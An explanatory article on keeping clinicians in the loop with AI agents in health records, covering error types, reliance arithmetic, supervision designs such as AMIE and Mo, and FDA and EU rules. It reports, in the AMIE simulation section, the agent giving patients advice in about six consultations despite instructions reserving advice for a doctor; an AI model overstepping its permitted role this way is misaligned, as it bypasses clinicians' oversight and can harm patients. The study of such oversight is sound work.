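# Keeping clinicians in the loop when AI agents answer questions, give second opinions and cross-check findings

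## What AI agents do inside clinical software, and what oversight means

A clinical AI agent is a system built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that reads clinical information, may use tools such as record search, and returns answers, advice or drafts to a clinician. Hospitals now run such agents inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians read and write notes, orders and results. In a short review of the field, Ardic (2026) distinguishes agents from older decision-support software by their ability to plan towards a goal, use other tools, and change course based on what those tools return. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard that a hospital has to supply for clinical deployment, rather than as one of the features that define an agent.

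Hospitals oversee AI agents in two main ways. With a clinician in the loop, each output needs the clinician's approval before it takes effect. With a clinician on the loop, the agent acts first, and the clinician supervises, checks a sample of its outputs or intervenes. The first arrangement is much more common. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users in the United States in late 2025. They found no agreed meaning of "agentic" and near-total human oversight in practice, regardless of what the marketing promised.

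### One visit

In an invented but ordinary case, a 71-year-old woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, sees her doctor about swollen ankles and a sore knee. The doctor uses a chat panel in the EHR to ask how her kidney function is. The agent answers that it is stable and gives a filtration rate of 62, with a link to a blood test from February. The link works and the number matches, but another hospital measured 38 in October, and the agent never retrieved that result. The doctor has to judge whether 62 is also the latest value, and the only clue in the answer is the test's date.

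The doctor then turns to the patient's swollen ankles. The doctor suspects amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that often causes swelling, and asks for a second opinion, meaning the agent's own assessment of the case to compare with the clinician's. The agent lists heart failure first and suggests a blood test for it. No entry in the record settles who is right, so the doctor has to weigh the agent's reasoning. The doctor would also need to notice that the agent ranked kidney disease, another cause of swelling, low because of that February result.

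Finally, the doctor prescribes ibuprofen for the knee. This triggers a cross-check, an automatic review of what the clinician has written or ordered (AI Consult, a tool used in Kenyan clinics, works this way). The alert correctly warns that taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises the risk of bleeding. The doctor may have seen a dozen useless alerts that day and dismiss this one unread, a habit known as alert fatigue. A doctor who does read it still has to decide whether it justifies changing the plan. The alert also doesn't mention that ibuprofen can harm the patient's kidneys, so a doctor who keeps the ibuprofen and adds a stomach-protecting drug has responded to the alert but missed the risk to her kidneys.

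### From a question to an answer

Developers train a large language model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model then generates text one token at a time. Further training gets it to follow instructions and work through problems. The trained model contains a great deal of general medical knowledge. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's model Darwin answered every question correctly on MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported this as a first.

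That training included nothing about the woman with the swollen ankles, so any information the model uses about her has to be in its context window, the text it can take in at once, when it writes the answer. A person or software therefore has to choose which parts of her record to include.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians use Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR. The clinician opens a tab in the EHR and chooses which data sources and time range to include. The platform assembles those parts of the record, mostly in a standard exchange format called FHIR, and loads them into the model's context window. If a record is too long for the window, the software splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. Most answers take under 20 seconds. Long records can take 50, and about two-thirds of that time is spent assembling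 the record.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool that Duke University's health system built. Scout searches notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes in several steps, and then the model writes an answer with a citation for every claim. Each citation is a provenance link, which connects a statement in the agent's answer to the record entry or publication it came from. Clicking a citation in Scout opens the source note or value. The median answer took about 40 seconds.

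In a simpler version of the same idea, *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 a set of tools for searching the record database at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and let it choose which to use. The model handled simple retrieval almost perfectly but had more trouble with complex tasks.

Either design can miss a crucial entry. A ChatEHR user can choose too short a time range. Between May and July 2026, Duke's developers gradually replaced Scout's unlimited "all-time" search with a two-year window. All-time searches had cost a median of $1.51 each, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. The change is a sensible way to save money, but the search now misses a drug reaction recorded only in a 2021 note.

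### How answers go wrong

The crudest error is an invented fact, usually called a hallucination, which has no basis in the record. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from an inaccuracy, which contradicts the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. They checked the claims in 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote for clinicians between September and December 2025 against the source records, using a method adapted from an existing fact-checking system. They estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half averaged more than three and a half.

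A fault in an earlier part of the software can also lead a model to invent an answer. While testing Scout in May 2026, Duke's developers found that a retrieval component could, rarely, fail after it had begun to return evidence. The software had already run its only check for evidence, so the model would then write its final answer with nothing to support it. The developers moved that check to the last step before the answer.

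A stale or missed fact, like the February kidney result, is harder to notice because every statement in the answer can be true and every link can work. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, a help page for clinicians whose hospitals connect ChatGPT to their records, tells clinicians to check the relevant dates as well as the source record before relying on a response.

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct facts. When Shah and colleagues manually reviewed errors from ChatEHR's pilot, they found events in the wrong order, muddled numbers and actions credited to the wrong person, but also misread plans of care, such as a lung work-up described as a heart work-up. Duke's clinicians caught a worse example in April 2026, while testing a discharge-summary task. The model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked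 plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. No affected summary reached a patient's chart. The fix was to have Scout copy medication information word for word and to forbid it from calculating doses.

Published hallucination rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers treated inferences. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites rates of 15 to 35% in generated clinical notes, but objects that such studies typically require strict factual grounding for every statement. By that standard, a sound medical inference counts as a fabrication if nobody had written it down.

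Omissions appear to be the most dangerous of these errors, and they are the hardest for a reviewer to catch because there is no sentence to check. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark of 100 cases in which a doctor consults a specialist electronically, plus 1,000 variants. Twenty-nine physicians marked individual actions as beneficial or harmful, and the benchmark also counts the harm of doing nothing. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarizes the benchmark's results for 20 models and four clinical tools that search the literature. Recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

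Newer models show the same pattern. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six of them separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions, and all six scored higher for omissions. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for harmful advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09, but 18 of its 125 outputs were blank and counted as the most severe omissions. Without the blanks, its omission score drops to about 0.65, still several times its score for harmful advice.

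### Following advice and refusing it

Whatever the type of error, the clinician ends up either following the advice or not, and the advice is either right or wrong.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The agent helps | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error reaches the patient's care | The clinician catches the error |

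Over-reliance means following the agent's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence for it warrants, is one cause of over-reliance. But a doctor with two minutes left and no access to the outside hospital's results may follow a wrong answer without any bias. The table is also a simplification. The ibuprofen alert was correct but incomplete, so a doctor could follow it exactly and still harm the patient.

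Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians accept an agent's advice, but they can learn almost nothing about oversight from that number alone. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and two departments each accept 850. Clinicians in the first department accept 765 of the right ones and 85 of the wrong ones, while those in the second accept 840 right and 10 wrong. Both departments have an acceptance rate of 85%, but the second stops 90 of the 100 errors. The first accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so its review works no better than discarding 15% of the recommendations at random.

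They differ in how often clinicians follow right advice (85% versus 93%) and how often they follow wrong advice (85% versus 10%). The gap between these two rates measures how well the clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Both rates are needed because a clinician can get a perfect record on wrong advice by rejecting everything, or on right advice by accepting everything.

Calculating either rate requires someone to determine which recommendations were right. That is expensive, which probably explains why acceptance counts are much more common.

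### What hospitals run in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals and other healthcare organisations, in January 2026. On 1 September it connected the product to Epic, the EHR software used in many large American hospitals. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) suggests questions such as what has changed since a patient's last visit, and describes answers that point to supporting entries in the chart. It names seven launch partners, including HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and UCSF. The connection is read-only for now, so it cannot place orders, change the record or message patients. This design keeps clinicians in the loop because they have to carry anything useful from an answer into the patient's care themselves.

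OpenAI also published safety ratings from physicians, who reviewed responses across 27 clinical uses. Of the 4,363 ratings, 99.1% were "safe" and roughly 39 were not. These ratings cover only the responses, so they don't measure whether a busy clinician would have noticed the problem in those 39.

OpenEvidence began as a standalone search tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, with citations, and has since moved into electronic health records. On 3 December 2026, the company offered free integration to every US hospital (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that it already has partnerships with more than 500 health systems and provider groups.

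UTMB (2026), the University of Texas Medical Branch, is one of the company's hospital customers. It put the tool inside its EHR in March and reported in September that more than half of its clinicians actively use it. Cedars-Sinai (2026), a customer in Los Angeles, announced in May that its physicians, nurses, pharmacists and therapists could get answers that take account of a patient's medications, allergies and past procedures. Six months after the launch there, according to the company, over 60% of queries drew on the patient's record. When an answer draws on the record, a doctor can use a guideline citation to check the general claim, but also has to check whether the agent had the right facts about the patient.

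In August 2026, Abridge, best known for software that drafts visit notes from recorded conversations, extended an AI agent connected to patient charts across more than 300 health systems (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*).

Some hospitals build their own AI assistants. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in September 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts on 9 July 2026. Including an earlier trial and limited launch, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks on Scout from September 2025 to early August 2026. A university hospital in Brussels runs an assistant on its own servers.

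Scout is designed to find and summarise information, and it does not diagnose or recommend treatment. In practice, though, lookup and judgement are hard to separate. Summaries made up 40% of tasks, but in about 15% of tasks users asked Scout to evaluate or derive something from the record. Among registered nurses, that share was 43%.

### Old models in the trials

Most completed trials in which clinicians worked with an AI system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, or one of similar strength. Those models are far weaker than those available in December 2026. The lag comes from the pace of academic publishing, as Handler (2026) acknowledges in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, which presents a Stanford-Harvard review of the clinical AI research of 2025. Many of the studies in that review used models that newer ones had already replaced.

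Findings about the model itself go out of date fastest. In one experiment that Handler describes, researchers rewrote exam questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers", and the accuracy of some leading systems fell by more than a third. A current model may not show the same drop. Even a perfect exam score wouldn't show how well an agent handles a messy chart, yet nearly half of the more than 500 studies in another review tested models on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports average scores of 67.1% for medication safety and 57.3% for discharge planning on a benchmark built around record-based work, but the strongest models of December are newer than that test.

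Findings about clinicians should last longer. When researchers plant a wrong recommendation and count how many doctors follow it, the result depends little on how strong the model is. Over-reliance may still rise somewhat with stronger models, because their remaining errors are likely to be more plausible, like Scout's dose totals, and clinicians who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. An over-reliance rate from an older trial is therefore a reasonable first guess for a newer agent, but quite possibly too low.

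A better model reduces the number of errors that get through, even if clinicians review its advice no more carefully. Suppose the agent from the earlier example improves until 990 of its 1,000 recommendations are right. The careless department, which still follows 85% of recommendations whether they are right or wrong, now lets through eight or nine errors instead of 85. It also rejects about 148 correct recommendations. The careful department catches nine of the ten errors but rejects 66 correct recommendations. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the nine errors were and how often the clinicians' own plans in the 66 cases were just as good.

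Over-reliance also gets harder to measure when errors are rare. If an agent makes ten errors per 1,000 recommendations, a hospital has only ten chances to see how its clinicians respond to wrong advice. Even if they catch all ten, the true rate at which they follow wrong advice could be as high as one in four, at the usual 95% confidence level.

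## Deciding what the agent may do and when a clinician must approve

A hospital that connects an agent to its records has to decide, for each task, whether a clinician must approve the output before it takes effect. The usual starting point is to distinguish recommending an action from taking it. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe agents that search the record, retrieve guidelines and do other preparatory work, while a clinician explicitly approves any high-impact action. This division is sensible, but the hospital still has to work out which actions are high-impact and whether the clinician who approves them would notice a mistake.

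### Sorting tasks by their worst error

"Medication support" is too broad to sort, because it covers both looking up a dose and sending a prescription to a pharmacy. It works better to take one narrow action at a time, imagine the worst plausible error, and answer four questions about it:

1. How badly could the error hurt a patient?
2. Can someone undo it, and until when? A draft message does no harm until somebody sends it.
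3. Can the clinician check the output in the time available? If checking means redoing the task, a busy clinician will probably approve without checking.
4. How soon would the error show if nobody looked for it? A wrong appointment time comes to light within days, but a missing allergy can go unnoticed for years.

When an agent could make a serious error that nobody can undo, a clinician should approve its output before it takes effect. But approval doesn't make the task safe if the clinician can't check the output. In that case, the hospital has to narrow the task, set aside more time for checking, or make the output easier to check. Duke's developers did the last of these when they had Scout copy medication information word for word instead of adding up doses.

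If staff can undo an error for a known period, a clinician can review the output afterwards, as long as they do so before that period ends. For minor errors, checking a sample is usually enough. If those errors also tend to stay hidden, reviewers have to compare the sampled outputs with the original record, because they can't rely on complaints to reveal them.

| Task | Worst plausible error | Can someone undo it? | Can the clinician check it in time? | When would it show? | Suitable arrangement |
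|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a record | Leaves out an allergy or a blood thinner | Until someone acts on the summary | Single statements yes, omissions no | When the patient is harmed, or never | Clinician reads it beside key facts taken directly from the record; staff audit a sample |
| Answering a dosing question | Gives an overdose | Until the patient takes the drug | Yes, if the answer shows its source and the patient's values | Hours to weeks | Clinician approves the dose and places the order |
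| Drafting a patient message | Reassures a patient about a dangerous result | Until someone sends it, and only partly afterwards | Yes, with the result open | Possibly months | Clinician approves before sending |
| Renewing a prescription | Continues a drug that has become unsafe | Until the patient takes it | Depends on the drug | Weeks to months | Approval first for risky drugs; review before collection for a short list of stable ones |

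Summarising is the hardest of these tasks to supervise, although it looks like the safest. It is also spreading. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with an Epic tool that pulls insights from patient records for office visits. A clinician reads each summary and so is nominally in the loop, but can find omissions only by reading the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Showing allergies, current medicines and recent results directly from the record, next to the summary, would probably protect patients better than requiring a clinician's signature.

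A dosing answer is riskier but easier to check. The clinician needs to see the dosing guidance, weight and kidney function that the agent used, with their dates. For the woman on apixaban, a dose based on February's filtration rate of 62 would look fine unless the date was visible.

Patient messages are easy to check when the clinician already has the relevant information open. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Epic's assistant Art drafts a plain-language note while the clinician is looking at the lab or imaging result, and the clinician then reviews and edits the draft. A careful check at that point could take under a minute. If the same clinician had to approve forty drafts at the end of the day, checking them would mean reopening forty results, which the clinician probably wouldn't do.

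The approval a renewal needs should depend on the drug. Where the law allows, an agent could renew a blood-pressure tablet at an unchanged dose for a patient with recent blood tests, and a pharmacist could review the renewal in the hours before the patient collects it. Renewing apixaban or an opioid should wait for a clinician's approval. Taking the patient's request is a separate task. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, describes phone agents that handle routine calls on their own, including prescription requests. A misheard request is easy to correct if a clinician still decides on the renewal.

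### Approval, live supervision, deadlines and sampling

Most of what researchers know about these arrangements comes from agents that talk to patients. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that could take a history but had to leave all individual advice to a doctor. One component ran the conversation, and another checked each reply and rewrote any that contained a diagnosis or recommendation. After the interview, a third component wrote up the case and drafted a message to the patient.

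A primary care physician then opened the case on a review screen that showed the transcript beside the note. The physician could edit the note and the message, and then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. This is a fairly pure example of approving each output, and it is convenient because the physician didn't have to be present during the interview.

Patient actors played 60 scenarios with AMIE and with two groups of clinicians working under the same rule: early-career doctors, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. AMIE followed the rule in 90% of consultations, compared with 71.7% for the early-career doctors. In about six of AMIE's 60 consultations, some advice reached the patient despite both its instructions and the screening component. AMIE also asked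 about 64.2% of the warning symptoms on each scenario's checklist, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups.

The reviewers approved AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study, although the comparison is rough because the times come from different studies.

Live supervision takes much more clinician time. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. This version gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, and the clinic sent the doctor the transcript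 and a summary.

A physician, unseen by the patient, watched every conversation over a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, the chat caused significant distress, there was potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. After each chat, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to check that the supervision was working.

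Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished, and the supervisors stopped none of those conversations. But they did speak to patients on three occasions, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

Having no stops in 100 conversations also doesn't show that the agent is safe enough to leave unsupervised. The true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. In general, *n* conversations without an incident rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*, so a hospital that wants to show a rate below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 incident-free conversations. Triage staff had also ruled out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two patients still got through these exclusions and revealed the real reason for their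 visit only when they talked to the chatbot.

The doctor at the appointment was supposed to be a further check, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Research staff had to email these documents because AMIE wasn't connected to the EHR. Clinicians can therefore be formally in the loop without having reviewed the agent's work, though better software would fix some of this.

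Alan, a French health insurer that also runs a medical chat service, instead let its chatbot Mo answer patients immediately and required a general practitioner (GP) to rate each message within 15 minutes. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week trial of this arrangement, which Alan funded. The GP could stop Mo at any time or hide a message, which meant taking over the conversation. After every chat, the GP also had to review the whole exchange and contact the patient.

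Mo screened out 640 of 1,566 conversations as unsuitable, mostly because they involved insurance questions or signs of mental distress. The researchers randomised the other 926, and 298 patients completed a conversation with Mo. The GPs reviewed 1,265 messages, rated 45 poor and hid three. They flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies but judged no conversation dangerous overall. Patients who were offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who were not (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5), but only a fifth of patients gave a rating.

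Mo's median reply time was 0.2 minutes, the patient's was 1.1 minutes, and Mo sent about four messages per conversation. A patient could therefore finish a chat in a little over five minutes, while the GP had fifteen minutes to look at it. This probably made the mandatory contact afterwards the more important safeguard, because it gave the GP a chance to correct bad advice before the patient had done much with it, but it wouldn't help a patient who needed an ambulance. The GPs who supervised Mo also supplied the safety ratings, so the safety figures leave out any error they missed.

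Sampling takes the least clinician time, and we can estimate from Mo's numbers what it would miss. Suppose Alan had reviewed a random 5% of messages after the fact, or about 63. That sample would have contained two or three of the 45 poor messages, enough to suggest roughly how common they were. It would have had only a 14% chance of containing any of the three messages that the GPs hid. Sampling also comes too late for the patients whose messages are in the sample, unless someone contacts them. It suits an agent whose errors are minor, or one with a long record under closer supervision.

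Neither Alan nor the Boston clinic let clinicians review only a sample of the agent's work. Alan widened access to Mo in stages, first to its own employees, then to a small share of members with specially trained GPs supervising, and then to half of its members, but a GP still had to review every message. Brodeur and colleagues expect further supervised studies to show which cases an agent could handle with a clinician on the loop.

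### Does approval make care safer?

Supporters of approval argue that clinicians know things the agent doesn't, and that someone must be accountable for the decision. Their best evidence is from the Boston clinic, where physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors and nurse practitioners, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE had only its chat with the patient, while the clinicians had examined the patient, could read the medical record, and in many cases had also read AMIE's chat.

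A hospital can give the agent the patient's chart, and many agents in late 2026 already have it. These agents also run on stronger models than the Gemini 2.5 versions behind AMIE in this study. Together, these should close part of the gap. But the chart won't include what the doctor felt when pressing on the patient's abdomen, or that the patient's daughter has stopped driving her to the clinic, unless someone writes it down.

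A doctor can be accountable for work without having read all of it, so accountability is not a strong argument for requiring clinicians to approve every output. Vedadi and colleagues point out that physicians already take responsibility for nurse practitioners and physician assistants who work with considerable autonomy. The law may still set a stricter duty for some tasks.

Opponents of requiring clinician approval for every task argue that a clinician who overrules a more accurate agent will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. They would rather let the agent handle some tasks from start to finish so that clinicians can spend their time on the rest. The simulated AMIE study provides the most direct evidence for this argument. After the reviewing physicians edited AMIE's notes, independent raters judged the diagnoses better in about four of the 60 scenarios, worse in 13 and no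 different in quality in the other 43.

This pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of the agent's outputs that are right, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review changes overall accuracy by

*c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

and so it helps only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the agent is right 80% of the time, the reviewer has to be four times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 95% the ratio has to be 19, and at 99% it has to be 99.

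A reviewer who corrects 60% of an agent's wrong outputs and spoils 5% of its right ones would raise an agent's accuracy from 80% to 88%, but would lower a 95% accurate agent to about 93%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the more accurate agent has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

The AMIE study is consistent with this. The same physicians, using the same screen, also edited the notes of the human interviewers, whose initial diagnoses were less accurate than AMIE's. Their edits improved diagnostic quality in 20% of scenarios for the early-career doctors, about 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and about 7% for AMIE.

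But supporters of approval have a good reply to the 13 worsened cases. The actors worked from scripts, and the reviewing physicians, who had only a transcript and a note, couldn't contribute much of the outside knowledge that is supposed to justify their review. Some of their edits cut AMIE's reasoning for brevity, which may have lowered the ratings without changing what would happen to a patient. Other edits removed invented details or added advice to seek more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues themselves think the study probably underestimates clinicians.

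The formula also counts every error equally. If the errors the reviewer corrects are on average twice as serious as the ones the reviewer introduces, review of the 95% agent does more good than harm after all. So even with the same agent and the same clinician, an approval step could be worthwhile for dosing and a waste of time for messages about opening hours.

It is difficult to decide in advance which work to hand over to the agent. For now, it is safer to divide work by type of task than to let the agent handle the cases it is confident about and pass on the others. When Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's internal estimates, its confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis, and higher confidence did not go with better accuracy. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to test that on its own cases before relying on the agent's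 confidence.

Neither side has yet shown that its arrangement leads to better outcomes for patients. The case against approval rests mainly on one simulation, and the case for it on comparisons in which the clinician had more information than the agent. Trials with real patients give reason to doubt that clinicians are good at telling right advice from wrong, which counts against relying on approval alone. A reasonable compromise is to keep the approval step for serious errors but have the reviewer look only for wrong facts, missing context and missed urgency, and require a stated reason for changing the diagnosis. The edits in the AMIE study suggest that this could keep much of the benefit of review and avoid some of the damage, but the study did not test it.

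### Dividing the work in practice

The opinion article *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this. Its "AI Resident", named after the doctors who train in hospitals under supervision, would prepare packages of low-risk work that follows a set protocol, with provenance links, for a clinician to review. Clinicians would mostly supervise on the loop, but at high-risk transitions the software would add "cognitive friction", a deliberate obstacle that makes the clinician stop and think.

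For example, an agent might collect test results, the medication list and the anaesthetic history the night before an operation. Staff would check a sample of these files. The software could leave the date for stopping the patient's blood thinner blank and require the surgeon to enter it.

The proposal's main attraction is that it puts the clinician's attention where an error would be worst. Its weak point is the label "low-risk". Collecting a medication list is low-risk if a pharmacist will check it again but high-risk if the surgeon will rely on it, so the hospital has to classify the package by how people will use it. The hospital also has to decide whether a clinician must read every package, in which case the AI Resident differs from ordinary approval only in that the paperwork is better prepared.

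*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a pilot of a voice agent cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, and that the institute is now extending it to all eight of its North Carolina locations. This frees a lot of nurses' time, but it is an incomplete measure of safety because the dangerous error is a call that should have gone straight to a nurse and didn't. A fever during chemotherapy can become life-threatening within hours, so reviewing a weekly sample of calls would catch a misrouted call about a fever too late to help the patient.

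Epic is looking at transferring much more work to agents. In July 2026, HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) described agents that two American health systems had built with Epic's tools to automate administrative tasks. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that by October the company was exploring agents for routine visits, to help health systems manage care and reduce appointment delays during staff shortages. A 2025 survey that Kayser cites found that patients in American cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor.

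A routine visit is too broad to treat as one task when deciding what needs approval. A blood-pressure check-up includes taking a history, reading the home measurements, deciding whether the treatment is working, renewing or changing the prescription and choosing when to see the patient again. An agent could probably take the history and collect the measurements with light supervision, but changing a drug needs a clinician's approval. The Boston study supports the first of these claims, but all its patients had an appointment with a clinician within five days, so it provides little evidence about an agent that replaces the appointment.

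Two patients there had a real complaint that differed from the one on the schedule. Nobody knows for certain that a visit is routine until it is over, so an agent that runs one needs a quick way to hand the patient to a clinician.

The time approval takes also limits how far such a plan can go. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports predictions that AI will let primary care doctors manage more patients, or replace them entirely. If reviewing a case takes 60% as long as a full consultation, as in the simulated AMIE study, a doctor who approves every case can handle about two-thirds more patients in the same hours. To handle many more than that, doctors would have to either review cases faster, with less chance of catching an error, or let some cases through without review.

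## Who answers for the decision

A doctor who approves an agent's output is usually legally responsible for what happens next. But most rules about review apply to the company that makes the software or the hospital that runs it. They affect the doctor indirectly, through what the software must show and how much paid time the doctor gets for review.

### What the FDA asks of the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of the software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one from 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. To escape regulation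 as a device, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

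FDA has relaxed the third condition. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment options. FDA now won't enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps chat agents, which often answer with one recommendation.

Software that advises patients directly still counts as a device, so companies have a reason to put a clinician between the agent and the patient, even if the clinician adds little. FDA suggests that some developers may need to run usability tests, but the exemption for clinician-facing software depends on what the software enables a clinician to review, not on how often clinicians review it.

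### Whether a fluent answer passes

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how the developers built and validated it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing or unexpected.

Two of FDA's examples show how demanding this is. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It passes because it shows the doctor which patient details it used, how it selected the studies, the full study reports, and which studies best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but FDA would regulate it as a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. A program therefore has to show the doctor how the evidence applies to the patient,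 not just list citations.

The ibuprofen alert is the easiest of the three answers from the visit with the woman on apixaban to exempt, since FDA names drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software. The kidney answer showed its source and date, which makes it much easier to review.

The second opinion on her swollen ankles is a harder case. FDA accepts software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and test results for a clinician to review. But this agent would have to show that it ranked kidney disease low because of the February blood test. It couldn't list the October result as missing, because it had no information that the result existed. It could show that it had searched only this hospital's records, and a doctor who read that would know to check records elsewhere.

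A language model's general medical knowledge is also difficult to trace. FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the underlying data represent their patients, and they can learn almost nothing about that from being told that a model was trained on "an enormous amount of text". Validation results for similar patients would be more useful. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of the answer. It may be a plausible argument for a conclusion the model reached some other way. An agent that answers a guideline question and cites a good source can probably meet the fourth condition. To meet it with a fluent second opinion, the agent would probably also need to show which facts it used, where it searched and what would change its ranking.

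FDA considers the fourth condition unmet when software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. This is one reason an alarm that detects sepsis from the patient's record is a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved this limit from its discussion of the third condition to the fourth, but still didn't explain when a decision counts as time-critical.

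FDA's examples all concern urgent medical problems, but a doctor running forty minutes late also lacks time to check an answer about a routine one. Suppose an answer cites five publications and uses six values from the record, and each takes 20 seconds to open and compare. Checking them all would take 3 minutes 40 seconds, or about 73 minutes a day for a doctor who gets 20 such answers. FDA explains that automation bias grows when users lack time to consider other information. The same applies in a crowded clinic, but the exemption assumes that the intended user of a non-urgent tool has enough time.

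### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations for people to decide on. Under Article 26, hospitals and other users of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

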